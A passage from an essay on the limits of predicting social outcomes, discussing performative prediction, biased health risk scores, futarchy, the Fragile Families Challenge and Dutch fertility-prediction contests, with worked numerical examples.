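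The philosopher Charles Taylor agreed with much of the paper but thought the argument did not need unpredictability. In *A Response to MacIntyre*, Taylor (1972) held that many human events are unpredictable because people's understanding of what they are doing is part of the event. This is a practical problem for anyone learning from old records, because their categories reflect how people understood their lives at the time. The US census, for example, did not offer "unmarried partner" as an answer until 1990.

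### Chance that compounds

Accidents cancel out only if they don't influence one another. When people copy each other, a small accident at the start can grow and make the total as hard to predict as a single case.

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), better known as the Music Lab. On their website, 14,341 visitors, many of them teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned some visitors to see only the names of the songs and bands, and their downloads served as a measure of each song's quality. It assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", which all started with zero downloads and also showed how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

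The eight worlds had the same songs and the same kind of listeners, so the songs' qualities could not explain why a song did well in one world and badly in another. Yet a song's popularity varied far more between worlds than it would have if everyone had chosen alone. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among listeners who could not see other people's choices, but first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five best by quality had only about an even chance of finishing in the top five. Hits were also bigger when listeners could see the download counts. Both the variation between worlds and the size of the hits increased in a second version of the experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity.

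The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything could happen to the songs in between. A record company that saw only the world in which "Lockdown" came first could easily have found reasons for its success. Governments are always in the same position, because they have records from only one world.

Watts and four colleagues later asked how much of this luck a better model could remove. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, write success as

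s = f(q) + ε

where q is "skill", meaning any stable quality of the person or product, and ε is luck. A forecaster who knew every q and the exact function f would be left with only the luck. The best possible R² is therefore

1 − (variance due to luck) / (total variance of success)

If luck accounts for 60% of the variation in success, no model can predict more than the remaining 40%, however much data it has.

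"Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems" tests how accurately the spread of posts on Twitter can be predicted. Its best model explained less than half of the variance, despite an enormous amount of data on users, content and past performance, including how identical content had done before. The paper also simulates posts spreading through a network, where everything could be known in advance. Much better predictions were possible there, but only if the posts were all of similar quality and the forecaster knew that quality perfectly. Small errors in measuring quality, or slight differences in quality between posts, sharply reduced the accuracy that was possible. The paper concludes that realistic limits are probably close to what its models achieved on Twitter, and probably lower still in systems where data are harder to get.

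Their argument from calibration is weaker than it looks, because a well-calibrated model can still lack a great deal of information. They cite an earlier Twitter model that explained only about a third of the variance but was very well calibrated, meaning that posts it predicted would spread widely did so on average. They take this as a sign that much of the remaining error is luck. But a forecaster who gives every tenant in Allegheny County a 2% chance of becoming homeless is also well calibrated, even though the county's data clearly separate higher-risk tenants from lower-risk ones.

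A limit on how well we can predict what spreads on Twitter is also weak evidence of a limit on predicting evictions. Songs and posts succeed largely because people copy one another, which is not why tenants are evicted. One misfortune can lead to another within a family, as when a lost job leads to missed rent and then to a court record that deters the next landlord. But we would need data on families to learn how much of the error in predicting their lives comes from such chains.

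Forecasts also improve once events are under way. A film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total revenue. Martin and colleagues call using such early results "peeking" and set it aside, because it cannot help a studio decide which film to make. A county that gives out rent grants can often use early results, because by the time a landlord files for eviction, much of what was uncertain a year earlier has already happened. By then, however, it may be late to help.

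### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A prediction of evictions, unlike a prediction of an eclipse, can change the outcome it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues formalized this problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it changes the distribution of the outcomes it is about. Machine learning normally assumes that this distribution is fixed, whatever the model predicts. In the paper's framework, outcomes come from a distribution D(θ), where θ represents the model's settings, so a city that switches models also changes the outcomes.

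Suppose that landlords would evict 30% of a group of families if nobody helped. The city publishes a forecast f, charities and caseworkers respond to it, and their help lowers the rate by half of f. The eviction rate is then

0.30 − 0.5f

A model trained on records from before the city published forecasts will predict that 30% of the families will lose their homes. The city publishes this forecast, help arrives, and only 15% do. The city then retrains the model on the new records and publishes a forecast of 15%, so less help arrives and more families are evicted.

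| Published forecast | Eviction rate that follows |
|---|---|
| 30% | 15% |
| 15% | 22.5% |
| 22.5% | 18.75% |
| 18.75% | 20.6% |
| 20% | 20% |

The only forecast that comes true solves f = 0.30 − 0.5f, which gives f = 0.20. Retraining approaches 20% because each round halves the distance to it. If people responded more strongly, so that help lowered the rate by 1.2 times the forecast, retraining would never settle, because publishing 30% would bring evictions down to zero and publishing zero would bring them back to 30%. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that an agency that keeps retraining always uses a less than optimal model.

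Among 1,000 families, 200 lose their homes if the city publishes a forecast of 20%, and 150 do if it publishes 30%. The families would prefer the 30% forecast, which is wrong because publishing it helps prevent evictions. An auditor who compared that forecast with the outcome would report that the model had overstated the risk by a factor of two, and might recommend replacing it with a model that leads to more evictions.

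Even by the Brier score, a forecast that turns out wrong can beat one that turns out right. Under the earlier formula for a group with a single rate, publishing 20% scores 0.16 and publishing 30% scores 0.15, because a rate of 15% leaves less uncertainty about each family than a rate of 20%. The best score, just under 0.149, comes from publishing 27.5%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term "performative risk" for this kind of measure, which accounts for the model's effect on outcomes. The review also distinguishes between trying to be accurate and trying to steer events. A city that cared only about steering could publish 60% and, by the formula, have no evictions at all. In practice, people would stop believing such forecasts and respond to them less.

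Forecasts can also make themselves come true, and this is harder to notice. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a lender that charges higher interest to people its model rates as likely to default. The higher payments make default more likely, so the lender's records appear to confirm the model. Some of these borrowers might have repaid a cheaper loan, but the records can't show this because the lender never offered them one.

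The outcome is still predictable in principle. A city that knew both numbers in the formula, 0.30 and 0.5, could calculate exactly what would follow from any forecast it published. But it cannot learn the 0.5 from records made before it published anything. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to treat the published prediction as another input when modeling the outcome. That requires similar families to have received different forecasts. If one group had a forecast of 10% and a 25% eviction rate, and a comparable group had a forecast of 30% and a 15% rate, the city could work out both numbers. In effect, it would be estimating a treatment effect, with the forecast as the treatment. The Lucas critique in economics describes a closely related problem, in which patterns break down when a government changes its policy.

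### Unpredictable from what information?

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, raise a more general objection to claims about a ceiling on prediction. They argue that researchers can show only that an outcome is unpredictable from a particular set of facts. A real model makes learning error because it has not found the best rule from its data. The error that even the best possible model would make is usually called irreducible error, but it depends on what information was measured.

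In the earlier example of defendants who look identical in the records, the best possible rule scored 0.21, but a judge who could tell the riskier half from the safer half scored 0.17. Nobody could score below 0.21 without the judge's information.

The unexplained half of the variation on Twitter could therefore be luck, but it could also come from unmeasured facts, badly measured ones or a poor model. Nobody can observe luck separately from the other three, so no study can show that it has reached the limit of what can be predicted. In the Music Lab, likewise, no fact about the songs could have predicted which world would favor "Lockdown", but someone who knew which listeners would arrive first, and what they liked, could have made a better prediction.

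Yan and Rahal expect new kinds of data to help predict people's lives. These include epigenetic measurements (measurements of chemical marks that affect how genes work) and essays that people wrote as children. They also note that how well an outcome can be predicted depends on the question. It is easier to predict whether someone will have a child than when, and easier to predict how she will vote in the next election than two elections later.

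Their logic is sound, but it supports less optimism than they sometimes express. They suggest that life trajectories "may be trivial to predict in the future", but if no study can prove a limit to prediction, no study so far can show that prediction will become trivial. A caseworker choosing tenants this month needs to know how well she can predict from the data her county holds, or could lawfully and affordably collect, and she can learn that from a study of existing data.

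The reply is also much stronger against the argument from ceilings than against Popper's. When Yan and Rahal split up the error, they assume that the relation between the facts and the outcome stays the same, and they acknowledge that in the real world it may not. A new discovery or a published forecast can change that relation. A city can measure the response to its forecasts once it has published some, but it cannot collect data on a discovery that nobody has made.

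## The case that records cannot settle what a society should want

Suppose a city could forecast perfectly how many tenants would lose their homes under every budget it might adopt. It would still have to decide whether preventing an eviction matters more than repairing a school roof. The argument that records cannot settle such questions is short, and it does not depend on any weakness in the forecasts:

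1. To choose between policies, a government needs a goal, or at least a way of ranking outcomes.
2. Records show what people did and what followed.
3. No statement about what people did, or what followed, entails a statement about what anyone ought to do.
4. Therefore the goal has to come from somewhere other than the records.

The third step comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he complained that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how the second could follow from the first. Scholars disagree about how to read the passage, as *Hume on practical reasoning* acknowledges, but whatever Hume meant, a conclusion about what ought to be does not follow logically from facts alone.

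In the earlier example of three households, a grant reduced B's risk of eviction the most. To conclude that the city ought to help B, one must add a premise, such as that the city ought to prevent as many evictions as it can. An official who would rather help A, the mother with a sick child, can accept every number in the table and reject only that premise. Logicians know of technical exceptions to the third step, such as that "it rained today" entails "it rained today or the city ought to fund grants", but no city could act on that conclusion.

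Records can still bear on many political goals, because people often hold those goals as means to something else. Someone who supports rent grants only because she thinks they prevent homelessness should change her mind if a good trial shows that they don't. This kind of evidence can't settle whether to pursue the goals that people hold as ends in themselves.

### A goal hidden in the choice of what to predict

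An engineer often sets a model's goal, without anyone debating it, by picking the outcome to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented the best-known case. American health systems use commercial risk scores to find patients with complex needs for programs that give them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people a year.

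Obermeyer and colleagues obtained one widely used score, together with medical and insurance records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its program if their scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The Black share of the list rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

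The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's cost for the next year about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they got less care for the same illnesses. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were. An audit that compared only predicted and actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

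Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the choice of outcome mattered by training three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest in holdout data.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
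| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of these outcomes is reasonable to predict, and the three models differ only modestly in how much cost or illness they capture. Yet one model places nearly twice as many Black patients among its top scorers as another. Doctors made the final decisions about most patients, but they barely changed the result. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

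The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers to predict a mix of health and cost instead, Black patients' excess illness at a given score fell by 84%. Better use of records largely fixed this model, but only after people had decided that the program was for sick patients rather than expensive ones, which they could not have learned from the records. Saving money was one of the program's aims, and a hospital that cared about nothing else would have had less reason to switch. Even the count of chronic conditions only stands in for how much a patient would benefit from the program, which none of the models estimated.

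### Seven objections to deciding by prediction

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that this case is typical. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They found 47 possible examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight closely, including the health score, the COMPAS risk score used in courts, and tools for hiring, lending and life insurance.

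They make seven objections and expect all of them to recur, because each arises from a step that every such project has to take, such as choosing an outcome, collecting past cases or using the model. They also say that changes in design or engineering cannot easily fix any of these problems. Their own examples suggest that they are too pessimistic about some of the seven and roughly right about the rest.

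| Problem | An example | Would better data cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction can lead to a bad decision | Higher bail for risky defendants can make them more likely to reoffend | Largely, if someone tests the decision itself in a trial |
| The recorded outcome is not the one that matters | Courts care about crime, but the data show arrests | Sometimes, as with the health score |
| The training data come from somewhere else | Some places using a national bail score have under a tenth of the violent reoffending rate in its data | Largely, with local and recent records |
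| People's lives are hard to predict | Some crimes happen on the spur of the moment | Partly, and nobody knows how far |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | COMPAS raised false alarms more often for Black defendants | No, short of perfect prediction |
| People cannot contest the result | Dutch parents wrongly accused of benefit fraud could not get errors corrected | No, this takes explanations and staff to hear appeals |
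| People adapt to the score | A proposed kidney score would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys | No |

The problem of unequal errors is partly mathematical. A score might sort two groups of 100 defendants each into high risk, where half reoffend, and low risk, where a tenth do. It rates 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second as high-risk. A high score means the same thing in both groups, but among people who never reoffend, the score rates 25 of 70 as high-risk in the first group (36%) and 10 of 82 in the second (12%). It also misses 5 of the 30 who do reoffend in the first group (17%) and 8 of 18 in the second (44%). As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, only a perfect score could mean the same thing in both and make each kind of error equally often in both. A court has to choose which inequality to accept, and Wang and colleagues are right to call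 this a political question.

Their broader conclusion is that such systems are illegitimate unless the developer can justify them. They have good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer, since vendors' claims have often gone unchecked. The health technology company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic's figures implied that the tool would rank a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not 76% to 83% of the time. Outside researchers later estimated that it did so 63% of the time.

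But the case against the whole category is weaker. Wang and colleagues chose their eight examples partly for how much was at stake, and the evidence for many of the flaws is partial or circumstantial. In life insurance, that is true of all seven flaws. Most of the flaws also affect human decisions. A caseworker has to guess at the future too, and tenants learn what to tell her. To reject a model, a city needs to know that the alternative is better, and in the bail study the alternative seemed worse. But that study only compared ways of choosing whom to jail, and didn't test whether helping people get to court would have worked better.

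Wang and colleagues propose several alternatives, including simple published categories and lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard, much like the one in Santa Clara.

### Learning values from votes and verdicts

An advocate of records can reply that votes, survey answers, jury verdicts and courts' published reasoning are records of people's values. A model could learn from them how a community weighs one claim against another. The official who must decide how much more weight to give the worst-off tenants could survey residents instead of guessing. A model of past decisions would also apply the community's values more consistently than its officials do, just as Dawes's formulas applied judges' own habits better than the judges did.

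This reply is strong, but Hume's point still applies. "Most residents would help household A first" is another statement of fact, and it tells us what the city should do only if we add that the city ought to follow its residents' wishes. Most people in a democracy would accept some version of that, so the reply leaves much less to argue about. But somebody still has to decide whose wishes count, whether to ask people before or after they have heard the arguments, and what to do when they disagree.

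Learned values are also harder to check than learned facts. If a model predicts that a court would rule against a tenant, testing it on held-out rulings can show only that it agrees with the judges whose rulings it was trained on. Wang and colleagues note that a model trained on human judgments reproduces all the faults of those judgments except inconsistency.

### Voting on goals and betting on policies

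In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a form of government that separates questions of value from questions of fact. Voters would choose representatives to define and measure national welfare, while betting markets would estimate which policies would raise it. A proposal would become law if a market clearly estimated that it would raise expected welfare. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson explained that democracy combines both people's values and their information, and that he would replace only the way it combines information.

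The markets use bets that are called off if a condition isn't met. Suppose, on a smaller scale than Hanson has in mind, that a city's voters want fewer evictions. Some traders bet on next year's number of evictions on condition that the city funds rent grants, and they get their money back if it doesn't. Others bet on the number on condition that the city doesn't fund the grants. If the first market predicts 4,000 evictions and the second predicts 4,600, the city funds the grants. People with no relevant knowledge lose money and eventually stop betting. The traders don't have to be human, so AI forecasters could take part.

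No country has tried futarchy, but Hanson points out that markets have done well on narrower questions. They have beaten racetrack experts on races, opinion polls on American elections and Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its own printer sales. Those markets predicted what would happen, but a city needs to know what difference the grants would make. Hanson denies that this matters, arguing in *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that a government should simply pick the option with the highest expected welfare. But if traders think that the city will fund grants only when its officials see a recession coming, they will expect more evictions with grants than without, even if the grants work. Comparing the two forecasts is sound only when the decision reveals nothing about other causes of the outcome.

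Goals are also hard to separate from beliefs as cleanly as futarchy requires. Suppose voters chose fewer evictions as a goal. A market might correctly approve a law that made it easier for landlords to refuse poor families, because evictions would fall, and voters would discover that they had wanted something else. Hanson responds that the measure can be broad and could include health, leisure and inequality. He adds that any consistent way of choosing has to put all values on a single scale, and that politicians already game votes, the measure we have now. He is right that every budget implies some trade-off between goals. But a legislature can reconsider the trade-off when it sees what a particular bill would do, whereas under futarchy it would have to notice the problem in the measure before the market passed the bill.

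Hanson's *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* even considers learning the measure of welfare from people's choices. In one version, juries or legislators choose between pairs of imagined national outcomes. Private groups propose formulas for welfare, and the official formula is the one speculators expect to predict these choices with the fewest errors. This would update a society's stated values as juries made new choices, which a model trained only on old laws could not do.

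### The laws of 1850

A system trained on American law in 1850 would have learned to return people who escaped slavery. The Fugitive Slave Act of that year required it and barred the accused from testifying. The system would also have learned that women could not vote. It might have scored very well on held-out cases from the same courts, because those cases reflected the same values. Tests of accuracy on past rulings therefore cannot detect the problem that moral change creates.

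The records of 1850 also include abolitionist newspapers, petitions and memoirs by people who had been enslaved. A more sophisticated system might have detected that rights had been spreading and predicted that this would continue. But it would have needed a reason to give the abolitionists more weight than the courts, and following a trend is not a safe substitute for such a reason. In 1907 Indiana passed a law allowing the forced sterilization of people it considered unfit. By the early 1930s more than half the states had similar laws, which many reformers of the day saw as progress.

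People in 1850 were no better guides than their records, since they wrote the laws. Overcoming Bias' *What Do I Want To Know?* similarly defends futarchy against the objection that we are badly mistaken about our values and would ask the markets the wrong questions, by asking why we should trust the objector's judgment instead. The comparison with 1850 does show that people need to keep the power to overturn learned values, because the change came from people who argued against the established answer and organized until they won. It does not show that officials should ignore those values.

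### When everyone's values are known

Even complete, current records of what everyone wants might not settle a decision. Suppose three councillors rank the three households. The first puts the worst-off first and ranks them A, B, C. The second ranks them by how much a grant would help, which gives B, C, A. The third ranks them by how long each has lived in the city, which gives C, A, B. Two of the three councillors prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever household the council picks, a majority would prefer another.

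The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. The council could avoid this one by having each member score the households and adding up the scores, but then it would have to decide how to compare one councillor's ten points with another's. It could also vote on two households at a time, but then whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the winner. A model can calculate the result under any of these rules, but which rule is fair is another question of value, and learning more about the councillors' preferences won't answer it.

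### Reasons, and someone to answer for them

A correct decision can also wrong the person it affects if nobody will explain it to her. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) proposes that anyone giving advice, of any kind, must justify it in a way that convinces the people being advised, and must actively seek out as many different counterarguments as possible. COMPAS fails this standard because it rests on hidden assumptions that obscure relevant criticisms.

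The Dutch benefits scandal shows what can happen when people have no effective way to object. Wang and colleagues recount that officials wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of fraud, many on the basis of incorrect data. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned, and so were held accountable in a way that a model cannot be. It is harder to tell who is responsible when an agency buys a score from a private company, because the company's engineers may have made what is really a policy decision.

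Choosing a method that can be explained sometimes means a measurable loss of accuracy. In Allegheny County, starting with the most recently homeless would have identified about five fewer future homeless people per hundred names than using the model. But a county that used this simple rule could explain its decision in one sentence to every tenant it turned down, and a tenant could correct the date of her last homelessness if it was wrong. Some counties might reasonably think the explanation isn't worth the lost accuracy. Human officials do not always give honest reasons either, but tenants can appeal their decisions, and voters can remove the elected leaders they work for.

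### Prediction as power

The philosopher Carissa Véliz warns more broadly in her book *Prophecy* (2026) that predictions are "often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge," a line quoted in Martin Cohen's review for The Philosopher, *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026). One of her examples is the astrologer of Louis XI of France, who learned that the king might have him killed. The astrologer predicted that his own death would come three days before the king's, and Louis let him live.

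She is persuasive about who chooses the question. A county that predicts which tenants will become homeless will watch tenants, although it could use similar records to predict which landlords will break the law. But she goes too far in *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms*, an essay for the Next Big Idea Club, when she writes that predictions about people become more accurate because we are determining what they do. Allegheny's model was accurate about years before its lists existed, so the lists can't have caused the homelessness it predicted for those years.

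Véliz also recommends treating unwelcome predictions as invitations to defy them. Cohen objects to her advice to live in the present, because people trying to stop a war or protect wildlife have to think about possible futures and seek power over them. In the podcast interview *Prophecy and Prediction*, Véliz makes the more practical demand that decisions be based on criteria people can see and contest. An agency could meet that demand and still use forecasts.

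Harford has a different worry, which would apply even if AI forecasts were accurate and nobody abused them. He compares asking a machine for a forecast to asking it for an essay. The result may be excellent, but the person who asked has missed the thinking that goes into writing one. Scenario planning is useful partly because it makes experts and decision makers work through possible futures together. Harford also cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarized. A council could keep some of this benefit by writing down its own forecast before looking at the model's, then debating the specific points where the two differ.

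## Individual lives: would more data make them predictable?

The best model in the contest to predict families' lives had a holdout R² of only 0.05 for eviction. Whether bigger registers would raise that score depends on how much of the error comes from limited data and how much from chance.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The contest used data from a study of children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000, which deliberately included many children of unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the parents at the child's birth and again when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They also questioned teachers, visited homes, tested the children's vocabulary and reading, and eventually interviewed the children. Before releasing the answers from age 15, they invited other researchers to predict them.

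*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest in which teams received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. Teams also received six outcomes from age 15 for half of the families and had to predict the same outcomes for the other half. The organizers kept back a holdout set and did not score predictions against it until the contest was over. 160 teams submitted valid entries, many of them using machine learning.

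Salganik and Edin give the best score for each outcome. The last column of the table shows how much the winning model reduced the typical error compared with predicting the average for everyone. This reduction is even smaller than R² because R² measures squared errors.

| Outcome at age 15 | Best holdout R² | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Material hardship, such as hunger or unpaid bills | 0.23 | 12% |
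| Child's grade average | 0.19 | 10% |
| Child's grit, or perseverance | 0.06 | 3% |
| Eviction | 0.05 | 3% |
| Caregiver took job training | 0.05 | 3% |
| Caregiver lost a job | 0.03 | 2% |

These scores are slightly inflated, because the organizers used the same holdout data to pick the best of 160 entries and to score it. The teams could also learn from children who turned 15 at about the same time as those whose outcomes they had to predict. An agency has to learn from people whose outcomes it already knows, who usually belong to an earlier cohort.

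The organizers compared the entries with a simple regression on four variables chosen by an expert: the mother's race or ethnicity, her education and her marital status, all at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. The best entries were only somewhat more accurate than this benchmark, and many were less accurate. This is consistent with Dawes's finding that fitted weights need many cases per fact, since the teams had far more facts than families.

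The teams used very different methods but made very similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth, and combining entries barely improved accuracy. The size of an error depended mostly on the family and hardly at all on the method. For example, nearly every team made large errors for children with unusually high or low grades.

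For yes-or-no outcomes, this pattern is less striking than it sounds. If every team gives every family a low risk of eviction, every team will be badly wrong about the families that are evicted and nearly right about the rest, even if all the stated risks are correct. But the agreement between teams suggests that a better algorithm would not have helped much with these data.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the six outcomes chosen for the Challenge were unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, they predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. They have used only half of the families so far, which may lower the scores a little, but on the outcomes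 that were also in the Challenge they did about as well as its winners.

Some outcomes were much easier to predict. The model scored 0.63 for whether the child's biological parents were married to each other, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. These tend to persist, so much of the later outcome can be predicted from an earlier measurement. A child's sex and height at age nine, for example, predicted height at 15 as well as the full procedure did. For the median outcome, the full procedure scored only 0.01 higher than a regression on a single variable. An agency with data like these could therefore predict which families will still be poor in six years far better than it could predict which parents will lose a job.

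### Two kinds of error

The Challenge showed that the predictions were poor, but it couldn't show why. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the expected squared error of any prediction into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

Y is the outcome, X is everything the data record about a person, and f(X) is the model's prediction. The first term on the right, irreducible error, measures how much outcomes vary among people who look identical in the data. The second, learning error, measures how far the model's predictions are from the true averages for such people. The earlier formula for defendants who look identical in the records, q(1 − q) + (p − q)², is the same split for a yes-or-no outcome.

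Suppose a group of children look identical in the data, but half have a grade average of 2.0 and half have 3.0. The best prediction for each child is 2.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the irreducible squared error is 0.25. A model trained on too few such children might predict 2.7. That adds a learning error of 0.04, for a total of 0.29.

"More data" could mean more families or more facts about each family. Data on more families would reduce learning error but leave irreducible error unchanged. More facts about each family would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because the model would have to sort through more possible patterns with the same number of families. Even if each of the Challenge's 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. An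 expert could cut the list to 1,000 variables and consider only those variables and pairs of them, but the model would still have 500,500 weights to estimate from the 2,121 families available to the teams.

Additional facts might reduce error that is irreducible with the facts already collected, so Lundberg and colleagues asked families what the survey had missed. They interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families, and deliberately chose many children whose grades the winning model had predicted badly. The person leading each interview did not know the child's actual or predicted grades.

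The model predicted a grade average of 3.06 out of 4 for a girl given the pseudonym Bella, but she reported 1.50. Her father had died unexpectedly and her mother had become depressed. Charles had a predicted average of 3.15 and reported 1.75. During the term his reported grades covered, he was doing his online schooling in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother put a stop to this and his grades recovered. These events happened after the survey at age nine, so it could not have recorded them.

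In other cases, the survey could have recorded more than it did. When Lola was young, her mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbor got Lola ready for school each morning and her grandparents later took them both in. Lola reported an average of 3.75, above the predicted 3.04. Hennessey had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest possible answer. In the interview, she described physical fights and said her mother had sometimes thrown her out of the house. Her average was 1.25, below the predicted 2.71.

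The missing facts differed from family to family (one boy's landlord had built him a gym in the basement), so the interviews did not produce a short list of questions that would have corrected the predictions. This is a good reason to doubt that a few more survey questions would help much, but the interviews do not show how much of the error came from each source. The families knew how the children's grades had turned out, and people readily find causes for what has already happened. A family may attribute a child's falling grades to the loss of a father, for example, even though many children lose a father and keep up their grades.

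### A whole country's registers

Government registers have far more cases than any survey. The Netherlands has some of the most detailed in the world, and a contest called Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands (PreFer) tested how well they predict births. Entrants used data up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 147 researchers' attempts.

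In one part of the contest, 41 teams submitted 69 models trained on a survey that asked about health, values, relationships and plans for children. In the other, 12 teams submitted 11 models trained on registers of the whole population, which covered income, education, jobs, housing and relatives, in most cases back to the mid-1990s.

The main score was F1, which combines the share of actual births that a model predicts (recall, R) with the share of predicted births that happen (precision, P). It equals 2PR / (P + R), and a perfect model scores 1.

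| | Best survey model | Best register model |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data with known outcomes | 987 | about 4 million |
| People in the holdout data who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| Recall | 66% | 64% |
| Precision | 91% | 55% |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Holdout R² | 0.53 | 0.35 |

The gap between the two models is smaller than it looks, because a high F1 is easier to get when the outcome is more common. When Sivak and colleagues retrained the survey model and made births equally common in both datasets, its F1 fell to 0.63. But the register model never outperformed the survey model. On the same 395 people, the retrained survey model had a Brier score of 0.09 and the register model 0.12, where lower is better. Predicting the base rate for everyone would have scored about 0.17.

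Both models had a higher R² than any of the Challenge's winners, so births are predictable to some extent. This is partly because the contest looked only three years ahead. The register model was best at finding births in the first months of 2021, whose mothers were already pregnant when the year began, and did worse on later ones.

The survey data could compete with four million register cases largely because the survey asked people whether and when they planned to have a child. A model using only those answers had an F1 of 0.64, and most of the 69 survey models scored no higher. Without any questions about plans, the best model's score fell from 0.76 to 0.65. A county might learn more by asking tenants whether they expect to be able to pay next month's rent than by linking another register, although tenants would have a reason to distort their answers if a grant depended on them.

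The register model improved with more training data, but barely so beyond about 100,000 people. With a training set about as small as the survey's, its F1 was 0.50. The survey model improved little after about 1,000 people, but Sivak and colleagues could test it only up to 1,688, so nobody knows how well it would predict if 100,000 people answered the same questions.

Combining the two sources helped a little. The survey model's F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.68 when it could also use the register model's predictions. Part of the gain came from facts that only the registers held, and part from the number of cases, since a register model limited to facts also in the survey helped only when it was trained on all four million people. The test included fewer than 400 people, so some of this improvement could be chance.

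It is easier to estimate how much of the error is luck for births than for most outcomes, because doctors know roughly how long couples take to conceive and how often pregnancies fail. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, plans for children, and luck in conception, miscarriage and contraception. A model given the first three facts had an F1 of between 0.86 and 0.94 on simulated survey data, depending on how many births in the simulation resulted from failed contraception. By this estimate, luck in reproduction explains between a quarter and three-fifths of the best survey model's shortfall from a perfect score. The rest could come from missing facts, imperfect models or other luck, such as in meeting a partner.

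Sivak and Stulp's July 2026 summary of the contest, *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data*, suggested that the modest accuracy may reflect the inherent unpredictability of life outcomes. The simulation supports this only in part. It shows that even an agency that knew everyone's plans would miss some births, but governments have no comparable estimate for evictions or layoffs.

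### Reading lives as text

Most of these models reduce a life to a table of facts and lose much of the order of events. Language models are built for sequences, so researchers have tried giving them life histories. The best-known early attempt is life2vec, published in 2023, which learned from the registers of six million Danes. It treated each life as a kind of text, with events in place of words, and predicted death and other outcomes.

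Newspapers reported that life2vec could predict who would die within four years with nearly 80% accuracy. That figure came from a balanced sample, in which about half of the people had died. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the records contained useful information. But the 80% figure does not mean that 80% of the people predicted to die will die.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 middle-aged people die within four years, and a model is right about 80% of those who die and 80% of those who live. It will flag 160 people who die, but also 1,960 who live, so more than nine in ten of those it flags will survive.

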